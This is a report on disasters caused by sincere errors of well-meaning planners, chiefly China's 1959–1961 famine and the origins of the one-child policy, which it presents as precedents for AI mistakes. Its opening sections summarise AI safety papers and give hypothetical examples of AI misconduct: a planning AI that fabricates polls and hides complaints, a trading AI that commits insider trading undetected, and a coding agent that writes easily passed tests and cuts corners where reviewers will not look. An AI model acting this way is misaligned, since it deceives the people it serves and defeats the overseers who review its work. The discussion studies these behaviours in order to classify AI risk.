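# Catastrophic errors by well-intentioned experts and planners as a precedent for AI

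## What counts as a sincere error, and the argument from past disasters to AI

Experts and planners who meant well have caused some of the worst disasters on record. The Chinese leaders whose policies led to the famine of 1959–1961 were trying to make the country rich quickly. The crew at Chernobyl were running a safety test the night the reactor exploded in 1986. Doctors have harmed patients for years with treatments that most of their profession recommended. Many of the bankers and regulators who failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis had trusted mathematical models of risk.

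These cases bear on artificial intelligence because AI systems now give advice and draw up plans. The argument from past disasters is that AI systems might cause a catastrophe through honest mistakes alone, as people have. Most other accounts of an AI catastrophe begin with a system that pursues the wrong goals, or with a person who uses one as a weapon.

A well-meaning planner can do harm by lying or by being mistaken, and these are different problems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from AI, gives a hypothetical example of an AI system that helps to plan a new city and chooses one layout for every neighbourhood. The system is aware that most people would dislike the plan but believes they would agree "if they knew better", so it fabricates polls in the plan's favour and hides complaints.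 In another of the paper's examples, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The line burns out and the power fails. The city planner also believes it is acting for the residents, but it knows the fact that would defeat its plan and conceals it, whereas the grid agent is unaware of the problem with the line.

### Sincere error and its neighbours

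A sincere error is a false belief or bad plan that someone adopts in good faith, wanting a good result. An expert is someone others trust for specialised knowledge. Experts give advice but need not decide anything. A planner is a person or body that sets out what many others must do, such as a ministry or the management of a power station. An expert's error does damage only if other people act on the advice, while a planner can directly order people to do something harmful.

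In this report, a catastrophe means thousands of deaths or a comparable loss. That is a low bar by the standards of writing on AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, reserves the word for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, such as the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. Chernobyl falls far below that threshold. A global catastrophe, which threatens humanity as a whole, is more severe still, and no human error has yet caused one.

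Malice is easy to distinguish from sincere error because the malicious person wants the harm. Someone who commits fraud may not want the harm, but is not sincerely mistaken either, because they state things they know to be false. The American tobacco industry is a familiar example of fraud. In 2006 US federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had "concealed and suppressed research data" on nicotine addiction and, as CNNMoney (2006) reported, that as late as 2005 they were refusing to admit harms they had "recognized internally decades ago". Tompkins County's press release on the ruling, *US Cigarette Companies Liable for Violating Federal Anti-Racketeering Statute*, attributes the denials to fear of regulation, lawsuits and lost profits.

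Lawyers have fairly exact terms for the states of mind between fraud and honest error. The US Supreme Court set them out in Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent case. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired an attorney to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court called this wilful blindness, which requires that a person believe some fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk of wrongdoing, while a negligent person should have known of such a risk but did not.

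A negligent error can still be sincere, since a careless engineer can believe every word of a false safety report. To call an error negligent is to judge the care that went into the belief, and sincere errors range from plainly negligent ones to ones that any competent colleague would have made. Recklessness is harder to classify, because a planner who sees a danger and accepts it is not mistaken about its existence. He may still be badly mistaken about its size, and that part of the failure is error.

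The hardest case comes from W. K. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1879). A shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that it is sound, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has weathered many storms, puts his trust in Providence, and by sailing day has "a sincere and comfortable conviction" that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths because he came to his belief by stifling his doubts, and thinks he would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived. On the definition above, the shipowner has the false belief but lacks the good faith. An official who discourages bad news until only good news arrives is in much the same position, and probably few large disasters in history happened without such a person.

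We can't directly observe what a dead planner believed, so a test of sincerity has to rely on conduct. Research institutions face the same difficulty when they try to distinguish a scientist's honest mistake from fabrication. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) advises them to check whether the lapse was a single event or part of a pattern, and whether most of the errors pushed the data towards the scientist's hypothesis. It also matters whether other researchers could easily have made the same error, and whether the scientist took reasonable steps to correct it. These checks also apply to planners, and the tobacco case suggests adding a comparison of what people said in private with what they said in public. The resulting test of sincerity has four questions.

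- Did the planner say the same thing in private as in public?
- Did the planner let bad news in, or take steps to keep it out?
- Did the mistakes fall in different directions, or did nearly all of them favour the plan?
- Did the planner change course once evidence of harm arrived?

No single piece of evidence settles whether an error was sincere. Errors that all lean the same way can come from wishful thinking as well as from fraud, and a late correction may only mean that the evidence arrived late.

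Sometimes the test is inconclusive. The Soviet famine of 1932–1933 killed some three to five million people in Ukraine. Historians such as Stephen Wheatcroft and J. Arch Getty regard it as an unintended result of collectivisation, the forced merging of peasant farms. Others argue that the government designed its policies to starve people, and Timothy Snyder points to measures such as the closing of Ukraine's borders to fleeing peasants in January 1933. Because historians dispute the intent so much, the famine is a poor precedent for honest error.

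### Four areas of AI risk

Shah and colleagues divide the risks from AI largely by asking who, if anyone, means the harm.

| Risk area | What happens | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI system is an adversary |
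| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | Incentives, culture and similar forces |

They warn that the areas overlap and do not cover everything. Their full definition of a mistake has three conditions. The AI system "did not know that the outputs would lead to harmful consequences" of a kind its developer had not intended. The user neither requested nor intended those consequences. And the sequence of outputs was "relatively short", so that the surrounding society stayed much the same in the meantime. One of their examples is a system that took a sarcastic remark for serious advice and recommended glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. A graver, hypothetical example is a system that, on request, designs a new chemical compound with destructive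 properties the system did not know about.

The condition about length matters a good deal for any comparison with history, because many of the human disasters took months or years. Suppose an AI adviser recommended a farming policy that starved a province over three harvests. Shah and colleagues would probably class that as a structural risk, their term for harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes stretch over so long a period that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. The historical cases can show whether people use that time. The comparison therefore needs a broader term, and "AI mistake" here means any harm that an AI system causes without knowing that its output would cause it, whether the harm takes a second or a decade.

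Other classifications of AI risk give mistakes less room or divide the risks differently. Grey and Segerie recognise misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and treat accidents as an "amplifier" that makes all three worse. In a conference talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) observed that the other speakers could not agree on whether there were three types of AI risk or four. He proposed dropping even the distinction between misuse and misalignment, since an AI agent acting on a bad order and one acting on a bad goal look alike after the first step. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith leave more room for error. They trace most foreseeable unsafe behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom that turns good values and knowledge into good actions. Of these, only harmful values involve anything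 like bad intent. A passage of the constitution reprinted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026) lists "mistakes by AI models" as a possible route to large-scale catastrophe, alongside misuse and harmful values.

### Where a mistake shades into misalignment

Whether a harm caused by an AI system counts as a sincere error depends on what the system knew, and Shah and colleagues define this knowledge very broadly. They count behaviour as misaligned if the harm has an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, so it must be present somewhere in the system or in its training. The system need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the system's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies outside the system, in the world. If a chatbot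 jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the reason is extrinsic and the joke counts as a mistake rather than misalignment.

This wide view includes behaviour that most people would call sincere in a human. Shah and colleagues describe an AI system that learns to trade shares. Its training rewards it for making money and penalises it when it is caught insider trading, so undetected fraud is rewarded. Such training may select for a system that comes to "honestly believe" its trades are legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraudulent step. They count this as misalignment. Like Clifford's shipowner, the trader is sincere by the time it acts, and the fault lies in how its belief came about. But the shipowner stifled his own doubts, whereas the trader's belief came from a process that its developers ran.

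Careless work raises a similar difficulty. In another of their scenarios, a coding system is rewarded for how many of its changes go into use. It writes efficient code with mediocre tests that are easy to pass, and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. In a human contractor, this could be anything from sloppiness to fraud. The DeepMind scheme also counts sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, as misalignment, although it may affect a planner in the same way as an adviser's honest mistake.

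The blog post *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* counts more failures as misalignment. In its example, a military drone might shoot a child because it cannot aim, or because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats, so it learned to shoot people in hats, and the child was wearing one. The post calls the second drone misaligned, and says the same of systems that invent answers because training rewarded them for guessing and never for admitting ignorance. In a comment, a reader asks why this usage would not make any departure from ideal behaviour misalignment, including ordinary buggy code. This is a strong objection. If "knowingly" keeps its everyday sense, a system that acts on a false belief it acquired in training makes an AI mistake, while a system that has the truth available and acts against it is misaligned. The choice of definition also affects the totals, because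 classing more trained-in false beliefs as misalignment leaves fewer failures to count as mistakes.

Measuring how consistently an AI fails only partly helps to distinguish sincere error from misalignment. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides AI failures into bias, where a system consistently pursues the wrong objective, and variance, where its failures are inconsistent and a second attempt often succeeds. According to the paper, inconsistent failures "will resemble industrial accidents". But a planner with a false theory of farming gives the same wrong answer every time. A consistent error can come from a wrong belief as easily as from a wrong goal, so consistency alone does not prove misalignment.

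### The argument in five premises

Much of the theoretical work on AI catastrophe concerns systems that are too good at what they do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) attributes the danger to "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence", where a sufficiently capable system pursues a badly specified objective until it causes a disaster. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates harms of that sort from harms that arise because a system is incompetent at some set of tasks. The argument from past disasters is about a particular kind of incompetence, since its human examples were mostly able people who were wrong about one thing that mattered.

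1. Capable, well-meaning people have caused catastrophes by error.
2. Identifiable conditions turned those errors into catastrophes.
3. AI systems are taking on advisory and planning roles.
4. The same conditions will hold in those roles, perhaps more strongly.
5. The usual safeguards will not reliably catch the errors in time.

Therefore an AI system could cause a catastrophe without misalignment and without misuse.

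The first premise is historical and depends on the test of sincerity, because if the planners were lying, their disasters are precedents for misalignment or misuse instead. The second premise matters more than it may seem to. Experts err constantly and catastrophes are rare, so error alone does little to explain why catastrophes happen. Two other likely factors are feedback (information about results that reaches people who can change the plan) and correction time (the time from the start of the harm to the end of the practice that causes it).

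The third premise is about present facts, and the fourth is a forecast. Shah and colleagues give one reason to take the forecast seriously: medical staff often pass on key information by word of mouth, so an AI system that sees only the digital records can make bad decisions without that information. On the fifth premise, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that layered AI safety techniques may share failure modes and so fail together. The paper is about alignment techniques, so it bears only indirectly on honest error.

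The conclusion is only that such a catastrophe is possible. Shah and colleagues accept this for scientific research, where an AI system might develop a harmful technology without seeing the danger, and for military use, where competition could push people to deploy AI despite extreme stakes. The disagreement is about likelihood. They credit standard safety engineering with making severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they think it should work about as well on the mistakes of AI systems.

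## Planning from false reports: China's famine of 1959–1961

China's famine of 1959–1961 killed more people than any other famine on record. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015), a statistical study of the state's grain policy, gives a range of estimates from 16.5 to 45 million deaths. The famine came during the Great Leap Forward, a campaign that Mao Zedong, the head of the Chinese Communist Party, launched in 1958 to turn a poor farming country into an industrial power within a few years. The party merged family farms into collectives and banned private trade in grain. Peasants ate in communal kitchens and could not move away, so if the state took too much of a village's harvest, the villagers had no other way to get food.

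The state took too much grain, partly because officials had told it that the 1958 harvest was about twice its real size. In planning from false reports, a plan depends on information from people whom the planner punishes for bad news. A lack of data is a milder problem. A planner without figures usually knows he lacks them and can keep a reserve, and his guesses will be too high about as often as too low. False reports arrive complete and on time, and nearly all of them err in the direction the planner hopes for, so asking the same people for more figures only makes him more confident. China also lacked data. According to Meng and colleagues, the government often needed more than a year to count a harvest accurately. A purge in 1957 had also removed many of its statisticians.

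Beijing also had little to check the reports against. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) points out that provincial officials' careers depended on the harvest figures they supplied. With the markets closed, Beijing could not detect food shortages from rising prices. The press printed only triumphs, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. Officials had also seen caution punished. In early 1958 Mao forced Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, to confess to excessive conservatism, and some cautious provincial leaders lost their posts.

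### Soviet agronomy in Chinese fields

Some of the optimism came from bad science. Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, rejected genetics and taught that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. He also denied that plants of the same species compete with one another. His doctrine, Lysenkoism, became official Soviet biology under Stalin, and many Chinese scientists adopted it in the 1950s as the advanced science of an ally. They liked the doctrine's view that anyone who understood how plants, microbes and soil interact could keep raising yields indefinitely.

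Seedlings of the same kind compete for light, water and nutrients, and crowded plants die or set little seed. Close planting relied on the claim that they do not compete, which implied that a field with five times as many seedlings should give about five times the grain. Deep ploughing, which the Soviet agronomist Terenty Maltsev had promoted, was meant to give roots more room. Taken to extremes, it buried fertile topsoil under poor subsoil and used up labour that the farms needed elsewhere.

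An honest trial would have shown within a season that close planting didn't work, but the famous trials were faked. In August 1958 the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, reported that a rice field in Macheng, Hubei, had yielded about 277 tonnes per hectare. The journalist Yang Jisheng (2008), in *大躍進中的糧食問題* ("The Grain Problem in the Great Leap Forward"), explains that local officials had more than 400 labourers dig up ripe rice from other plots and pack it into a single small field. To anyone who believed the report, it was strong evidence for close planting. About 70 of the roughly 400 people in the village that farmed the field starved to death over the next two years.

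### Qian Xuesen's estimate from sunlight

The claims gained scientific authority from Qian Xuesen, the country's most celebrated scientist. Qian, whose protégé Song Jian would later apply control mathematics to China's birth rate, was an expert on missiles. On 16 June 1958 he published a short calculation in *China Youth Daily*. Assume, he wrote, that plants can use 30% of the sunlight that falls on a field, and that a fifth of what they make with it is edible grain. The yield would then be more than twenty times the 2,000-odd jin per mu that newspapers were already reporting. (A jin is half a kilogram and a mu is a fifteenth of a hectare.)

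Qian gave a more careful version in a popular science magazine article that Yang Jisheng dates to September 1959. Wu Xiaobo (2009) reproduces the steps in an essay calling on Qian to apologise.

| Step | Jin per mu | Tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| A year's sunlight, all of it turned into carbohydrate | 940,000 | 7,050 |
| Leaves use at most a sixth of the light | 156,000 | 1,170 |
| Half the plant's weight is grain | 78,000 | 585 |
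| Cloud removes a quarter | 58,500 | 439 |
| The crop grows only in the warm season, so two thirds remain | 39,000 | 293 |

Even if every figure in the table were right, the result would only be an upper limit on yield, since a crop cannot store more energy than it receives. The real harvest of 1958 works out at about 1.6 tonnes per hectare. By Qian's own figure for sunlight, China's crops were storing less than one two-thousandth of the energy that reached them. Something other than light was limiting yields, such as water, fertiliser, pests or the plants themselves, so a limit based on light is almost no help in predicting what a field will produce.

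An upper limit on yields can show that a higher reported yield is false. In September 1958 officials in Guangdong reported a rice yield of 60,437 jin per mu, more than one and a half times the limit Qian published a year later. Nobody seems to have used his calculation to reject that report. Readers instead concluded that yields of a few thousand jin must be plausible because physics allowed them. Qian also relied on the reports he was helping to make credible. In his first article, he cited trial plots in Henan, where officials expected 1.6 million jin of vegetables per mu, as a sign that his estimate was not idle talk.

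The articles' influence is hard to judge. When Mao's secretary Li Rui asked him in March 1959 why he had believed the record yields, Mao answered that he had read Qian's article. But the first records appeared in print a week before the article did, and by 1959 Mao had good reason to shift some of the blame to others. The second article may have done more direct harm. It appeared as officials were searching villages for hidden grain, and Yang Jisheng thinks it helped convince them that there was plenty to find.

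### The harvest that doubled on paper

National leaders as well as local officials started the competition to report false harvest figures. In March 1958 Mao asked for dozens of examples of bumper harvests to publicise, and the party press published such reports. The *People's Daily* printed a wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu from Henan on 8 June and one of 5,103 from Hebei by the end of the month. Anyone who expressed doubt risked a "debate", which in practice was a public denunciation. Fan and colleagues compare the 1958 harvests that 22 provinces reported with the real ones and find that every province exaggerated. Jilin exaggerated least, overstating its grain harvest by 13%, while Sichuan overstated its harvest by 100% and Shandong by 308%.

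The leaders allowed for some exaggeration in these reports. Provincial offices had already cut the local figures, generally by 10 to 30%, before the national total went to Mao. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of farming, and the agriculture minister told him that a harvest figure of 425 million tonnes was fairly reliable and that 375 million would be safe to publish. Later official statistics put the harvest at about 200 million. Fan and colleagues cite an economic model in which a rational superior allows for flattery, so that it does not systematically bias his decisions. China's planners did allow for it, but they had no way of knowing how much to allow and guessed far too little.

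They then acted on the figure. In August 1958 Mao asked officials in Xushui county, near Beijing, how they would eat so much grain, and suggested that they might plant less. The Chinese Academy of Sciences soon had six institutes studying what to do with the surplus. Hundreds of its researchers later had to develop food substitutes instead. The land sown with grain shrank from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959.

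Grain collection figures should have alerted planners that the harvest reports were false. In October 1958, supposedly a record harvest year, the Ministry of Food reported that the state had collected about 15% less grain since July than in the same months of 1957. A planner could conclude either that the harvest was smaller than reported or that peasants were hiding grain. In January 1959 Zhao Ziyang, then a party secretary in Guangdong, reported that one county had uncovered 35,000 tonnes of concealed grain and that the shortage there was entirely an illusion. Mao endorsed the report and declared that hoarding was a problem all over the country.

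That belief had some basis. Meng and colleagues note that local leaders had under-reported harvests for years to keep grain for their villages or themselves, and some teams did hide grain in 1958. But an official with an empty granary and one hiding grain would both report a shortage, so reports of shortage no longer counted as evidence of one. Officials beat people until they "found" grain, and took whatever turned up as confirmation that grain was being hidden.

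### Quotas that could not bend

The state generally did not adjust its demands once the real harvest was in, which made false reports more damaging. Planners set each region's grain quota at the start of the year, using estimates of past output that were often two or more years old. Collectives had to deliver the quota in the autumn even if that left them too little to eat. The quotas were rigid partly because the state distrusted its officials, who had less to gain from lying if their quotas did not depend on what they reported.

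An invented example, simpler than the one Meng and colleagues use, shows what happens when a harvest fails under such a system. Suppose planners set quotas meant to leave every peasant 200 kg of grain a year.

| Kilograms per person | Richer region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 250 |
| Fixed quota | 100 | 50 |
| Food left if the forecast is right | 200 | 200 |
| Actual harvest, 20% lower | 240 | 200 |
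| Food left after the quota | 140 | 150 |

The harvest falls by a fifth in both regions, but the food left to eat falls by 30% in the richer region and 25% in the poorer one. Because the quotas are fixed, the peasants bear the whole loss, which is 60 kg in the richer region and 50 kg in the poorer. If the planners had revised the quotas after the harvest to leave everyone 200 kg, they would have taken 40 kg from the richer region and nothing from the poorer, and the cities would have been short of food. False reports make the peasants' shortage worse. If officials in the richer region had claimed a harvest of 360 kg and the planners had raised the quota to 160 kg, its people would have kept only 80 kg.

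Meng and colleagues find this odd result, with hunger worst where the land is best, in the records of 19 provinces. In ordinary years a province's death rate had no clear relation to how much grain it grew per head, but during the famine it rose with grain production. Because officials may have falsified both harvests and deaths, the study estimates production from weather, land and population. The pattern also holds when the study uses the number of people in each county who were born around the famine and were still alive in 1990.

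The countryside had enough food overall. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the grain left there could provide about 2,330 calories per person a day. That was almost three times the 804 calories that Meng and colleagues estimate were needed to avert mass death. The 804 figure looks low, but the average also exceeded the 1,871 calories they allow for heavy labour and healthy children. People starved because the food was in the wrong places, which fits the economist Amartya Sen's view that famines are mainly failures of distribution.

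Meng and colleagues then estimate how many deaths the rigid quotas explain. For each province, they project the harvest that planners would have expected from earlier years, subtract their estimate of the real harvest, and relate the gap to mortality. They attribute 32–43% of famine deaths to the quotas, depending on which other factors they include, and call the estimate crude. Strictly, it measures the harm from inflexibility, because the projected harvests are based on past output and not on the exaggerated harvest reports of 1958. Even with honest reports, the same fixed quotas would still have caused a terrible famine.

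Politics also contributed to the famine. In a 2011 study that Meng and colleagues discuss, James Kung and Shuo Chen found that politically radical provincial leaders took more grain, and that their radicalism explains about 16% of the deaths.

According to a provincial report that Yang Jisheng quotes, the Huaidian commune in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, harvested about 5,955 tonnes of grain in 1959, but its leaders claimed 23,050. The county gave the commune a quota of 6,000 tonnes, more than the entire crop. Officials collected almost 5,200 tonnes by searching and beating people. Between September 1959 and June 1960, a third of the commune's 36,691 inhabitants died.

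### Why the harvests fell

Grain output fell by 15% in 1959 and another 16% in 1960. The government blamed the weather, and officially called the famine the "three years of natural disasters". *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang 2001), the working paper behind a 2005 article by Wei Li and Dennis Yang, uses provincial data to divide the fall in output among its causes, and attributes only 16.2% of it to weather.

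Excessive collection of grain accounts for the largest share of the loss, 51.7%. Hungry peasants could not work properly, so each excessive quota reduced the next year's crop as well as the current year's food. The movement of labour and land out of farming accounts for 28.6%, and the communal kitchens, which wasted food after the harvest and ran short before planting, for 17.5%. Greater use of fertiliser and other modern inputs offset part of the loss. An and colleagues trace the policies to a false premise in Soviet economics, that large collective farms would be far more productive than small household ones. They regard the result as the kind of failure that Friedrich Hayek had predicted for central planning. Their breakdown does not measure the grain lost to close planting or deep ploughing, because it has no separate entry for either.

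It has none for pests either, and the government had also made a mistake about pests. In 1955 farmers told Mao that sparrows ate their grain, and he put the birds on a list of "four pests" to exterminate, with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Sparrows do eat grain, but they feed their young largely on insects. Zhu Xi, a biologist at the Academy of Sciences, warned that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried the same thing in 1744, suffered plagues of insects and had to bring the birds back from abroad. The campaign went ahead, and in 1958 and 1959 people killed about two billion sparrows by destroying nests, shooting the birds with slingshots and banging pots to keep them in the air until they dropped.

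*Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how killing the sparrows affected harvests. Nobody had counted the sparrows beforehand, so the study uses modern bird sightings, climate and terrain to estimate how suitable each county was for them. It then compares how harvests changed after 1958 in counties that had probably lost many sparrows and in counties that had few to lose. The harvest figures come mostly from local histories compiled in the 1990s, when there was little reason to inflate them. Before the campaign, harvests in both groups moved broadly in parallel. Afterwards, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an extra 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and suffer less from locusts, did not decline in the same way.

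The state meanwhile raised its grain quotas in the counties where the harvest had fallen most, apparently because planners expected killing sparrows to have saved grain. Combining the two effects, Frank and colleagues attribute to the campaign almost a fifth of the lost crops and 1.95 million deaths, about 6.5% of the famine's total. I trust the direction of these results more than their size.

The data don't include insect outbreaks, because counties kept no systematic records of them. The link between sparrows and deaths is clear for 1960 but much weaker over the whole of 1958–1961. The estimated death toll also rests on the assumption that the harm rose in strict proportion to a county's suitability for sparrows.

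The sparrow campaign went wrong without false reports, since a correct warning was available from the start. It ended fairly soon. In November 1959 the Academy sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat, and in March 1960 he replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. Perhaps this correction was possible because nobody had to admit that the harvest had failed.

### Lushan and the winter of 1959

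The best chance to stop the famine came in July 1959, when the party's leaders met at Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the Great Leap and voiced concern about famine. Meng and colleagues know of no other leader at that level who did so. They think the other leaders could have cut the autumn's quotas and saved many lives if they had believed him. Mao took the criticism as an attack, removed Peng from office and began a new campaign against "rightists".

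The campaign turned grain collection into a test of loyalty. By 10 October 1959 the state had collected 22.7 million tonnes, 50% more than by the same date in 1958, even though the harvest was smaller. Yang Jisheng quotes a report in which the Ministry of Food celebrates the speed of the collection. Tian Buxiao, the head of Tongwei county in Gansu, toured the villages and reported truthfully what he saw. His superiors denounced him as a "little Peng Dehuai", and he killed himself that October, aged 35. Search parties then went from house to house in the county for more than forty days, and beat more than 1,300 people to death or drove them to their deaths.

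Fan and colleagues put deaths at over four million in 1959 and over ten million in 1960. Deaths fell to about two million in 1961, when the central government finally sent relief, although the countryside had even less grain per head that year.

### How sincere were the leaders?

The leaders' conduct in 1958 is consistent with an honest belief that China had surplus grain. They took land out of grain production and had scientists look for uses for the expected surplus, which a government expecting hunger would not do. Comments on hoarding that Mao wrote to other officials in early 1959 also suggest that he believed the grain existed.

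The best evidence of good faith is a letter that Mao sent on 29 April 1959 to officials at every level from the province down to the production team. *Intra Party Correspondence* (1959), the version printed in a later Red Guard collection, tells them to ignore production targets from above and consider only what is practical. Mao writes that land that gave 300 jin per mu last year might give 100 or 200 more, and that talk of 800 or 1,200 is "mere bragging". He calls rigid orders on close planting useless and very harmful. He also tells officials, "State exactly how much you have harvested", and admits that pressure from above caused many of the false statements.

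The letter is also evidence against Mao. In it he explained clearly why officials lied, so he must have had some idea of what another campaign against "rightists" would do, yet he began one three months later. Thomas Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960: A Study in Wilfulness* (2006) dates this understanding earlier, to late 1958, when Mao condemned the overwork and hunger that were killing peasants and recognised political pressure on officials as a major cause.

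In *Key Arguments*, a summary of his book on the famine, the historian Frank Dikötter goes further and calls the idea that the state took too much grain by mistake "largely a myth", at most partly true for the autumn of 1958. He quotes Mao at a meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959, ordering the party to collect up to a third of all grain and saying it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Scholars dispute the meaning of that last remark. Just before it, Mao was warning against spreading resources too evenly, and some scholars, including Anthony Garnaut, read the "people" as a metaphor for industrial projects he wanted to cut.

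But Dikötter's case does not depend on the remark. By early April 1959, central departments had counted 25 million people without food in 15 provinces. China exported about 4.2 million tonnes of grain that year, a record, and kept exporting in 1960. In April 1960, one of the worst months, state granaries held about 20 million tonnes. Yang Jisheng calculates that half of that grain would have been enough to prevent the deaths.

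Fan and colleagues defend the view that Beijing was largely unaware of the famine. They use grain movements to infer what each level of government believed. By 1959, provincial officials were returning more grain to villages where the famine was worse, so they must have known of it. The central government, which decided how much grain each province sent away, did not take less from the worst-hit provinces until 1961. But leaders who knew of the famine and put exports and cities first would have moved the grain in the same way, so the figures show when Beijing began to act, which is not necessarily when it found out.

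The leaders do reasonably well on the four questions of the sincerity test until the spring of 1959. Mao's private statements about the harvest broadly matched what the party said in public, and by April he was asking for honest figures. After Lushan they do badly. They punished the people who brought bad news, their mistakes nearly all favoured the plan, and they took more than a year to change course. By then they resembled Clifford's shipowner, who kept his confidence by stifling his doubts. Some of them were probably worse, since they knew that people were starving and collected the grain anyway. The famine began as a sincere error, but most of its victims died after the leaders had stopped being sincere.

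## A model carried over from engineering: China's one-child policy

In September 1980 the Chinese Communist Party called on its members to lead the country in having only one child per couple. In its letter, quoted in The China Project's *One of the most troubling social policies of modern times* (2023), the party said it aimed to keep the population under 1.2 billion at the end of the century. Much of the scientific case for the one-child limit came from Song Jian, an engineer known for his work on missile guidance.

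The error in this case was to trust a technique because it had worked in one field, even though its assumptions failed in the new one. This is easy to confuse with using a good model on poor data, which better measurements would fix. One way to tell the two errors apart is to ask whether the plan would have worked with perfect data.

Song's data were also poor. His team put China's fertility in 1978 at 2.3 children per woman, while later figures for the end of the decade are 2.7 or 2.8. But even perfect census data would not have made it possible to control families with engineering methods.

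### From missiles to births

Control theory, Song's speciality, is the mathematics of steering a system to a chosen state. An engineer writes down equations for how the system changes over time, picks a quantity he can adjust, and calculates the adjustments needed. For a missile, the equations come from physics and the adjustable quantity might be the angle of a fin. The fin has no preferences that could affect how it responds to the controller.

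According to Bacaër's *A Short History of Mathematical Population Dynamics* (2011), Song turned to population after attending a 1978 congress on automatic control in Helsinki, where he learned that some European researchers were applying control theory to the subject. These researchers were worried by *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had written for the Club of Rome, an international think tank. The report used a mathematical model of resources, population and pollution to argue that the world economy was heading for catastrophe, and proposed voluntary birth limits as one remedy.

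One possible inspiration was a paper that the Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder co-wrote in the early 1970s. Its subject was how to choose a birth rate so that a population would be "steered" as quickly as possible from one age profile to another, according to Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy*. Olsder treated this as a mathematical exercise, but Song went home to China, where the government could try to put it into practice.

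Liang Zhongtang, a Chinese population scholar who opposed the one-child limit from the start, gives the best eyewitness account of what followed. In an essay on the policy's origins, Liang (2009) writes that Song gave the foreign papers to a colleague, Li Guangyuan, who began collecting data from the statistics bureau and the police ministry. In November 1978 Li asked to attend the first national conference on population theory. The organiser, the demographer Liu Zheng, thought an engineer didn't belong there and let him attend only as a listener.

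A year later, at a second conference in Chengdu, Li won over all the delegates. He told them that once he had entered the data, his computer could print a hundred-year forecast in under an hour. Liang remembers a senior birth-planning official on the platform listening with delight. A group from Xi'an Jiaotong University was doing similar work with computers, but it lacked the missile ministry's political standing and made much less impression.

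Leaders trusted Song for several reasons besides the printouts. He belonged to the defence establishment, whose scientists had already developed China's missiles, and few people outside the military could use a computer. UC Irvine School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) notes that he was also a protégé of Qian Xuesen, whose estimate of crop yields from sunlight had made the false harvest reports of 1958 seem credible. Qian was not an expert on rice or families, but when Song's team sent him its results, he forwarded them to the head of birth planning with a recommendation.

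Social scientists had nothing comparable to offer. Demography was only just recovering from two decades in which the party had treated much of it as suspect. There was also little independent review. Tian Xueyuan, an economist who signed Song's article in the *People's Daily* in March 1980, recalls that he also drafted the report of the party's meetings on population that year.

### The model and its projections

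Song's team sorted the population by age and moved it forward one year at a time. Bacaër gives the two rules, which in slightly simplified notation are:

P(k+1, n+1) = (1 − m(k)) × P(k, n)

P(0, n+1) = b × f × [h(0)P(0, n) + h(1)P(1, n) + h(2)P(2, n) + …]

P(k, n) is the number of people aged k in year n, and m(k) is the share of them who die within the year. Under the first rule, next year's 31-year-olds are this year's 30-year-olds minus those who die. The second rule gives the number of babies, where f is the share of births that are girls, about 0.487, and h(k) is the share of childbearing that happens at age k. The total fertility rate, b, is the number of children a woman would have in her lifetime if current birth rates at each age continued. In Song's version, b was the control input, corresponding to the missile's fin.

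The equations are correct as bookkeeping. Demographers had used almost the same ones for decades, and Song's team derived them again because China had so little contact with foreign science. If b stays above a critical value, which the team estimated at 2.19, the population eventually grows, and if b stays below it, the population eventually shrinks. The team started from 980 million people in 1980, held b constant for a hundred years, and obtained these results.

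| Children per woman, 1980–2080 | Projected population |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4.26 billion in 2080 |
| 2.3 | 2.12 billion in 2080 |
| 2.0 | Peak of 1.53 billion around 2050 |
| 1.5 | Peak of 1.17 billion around 2030 |
| 1.0 | Peak of 1.05 billion around 2000 |

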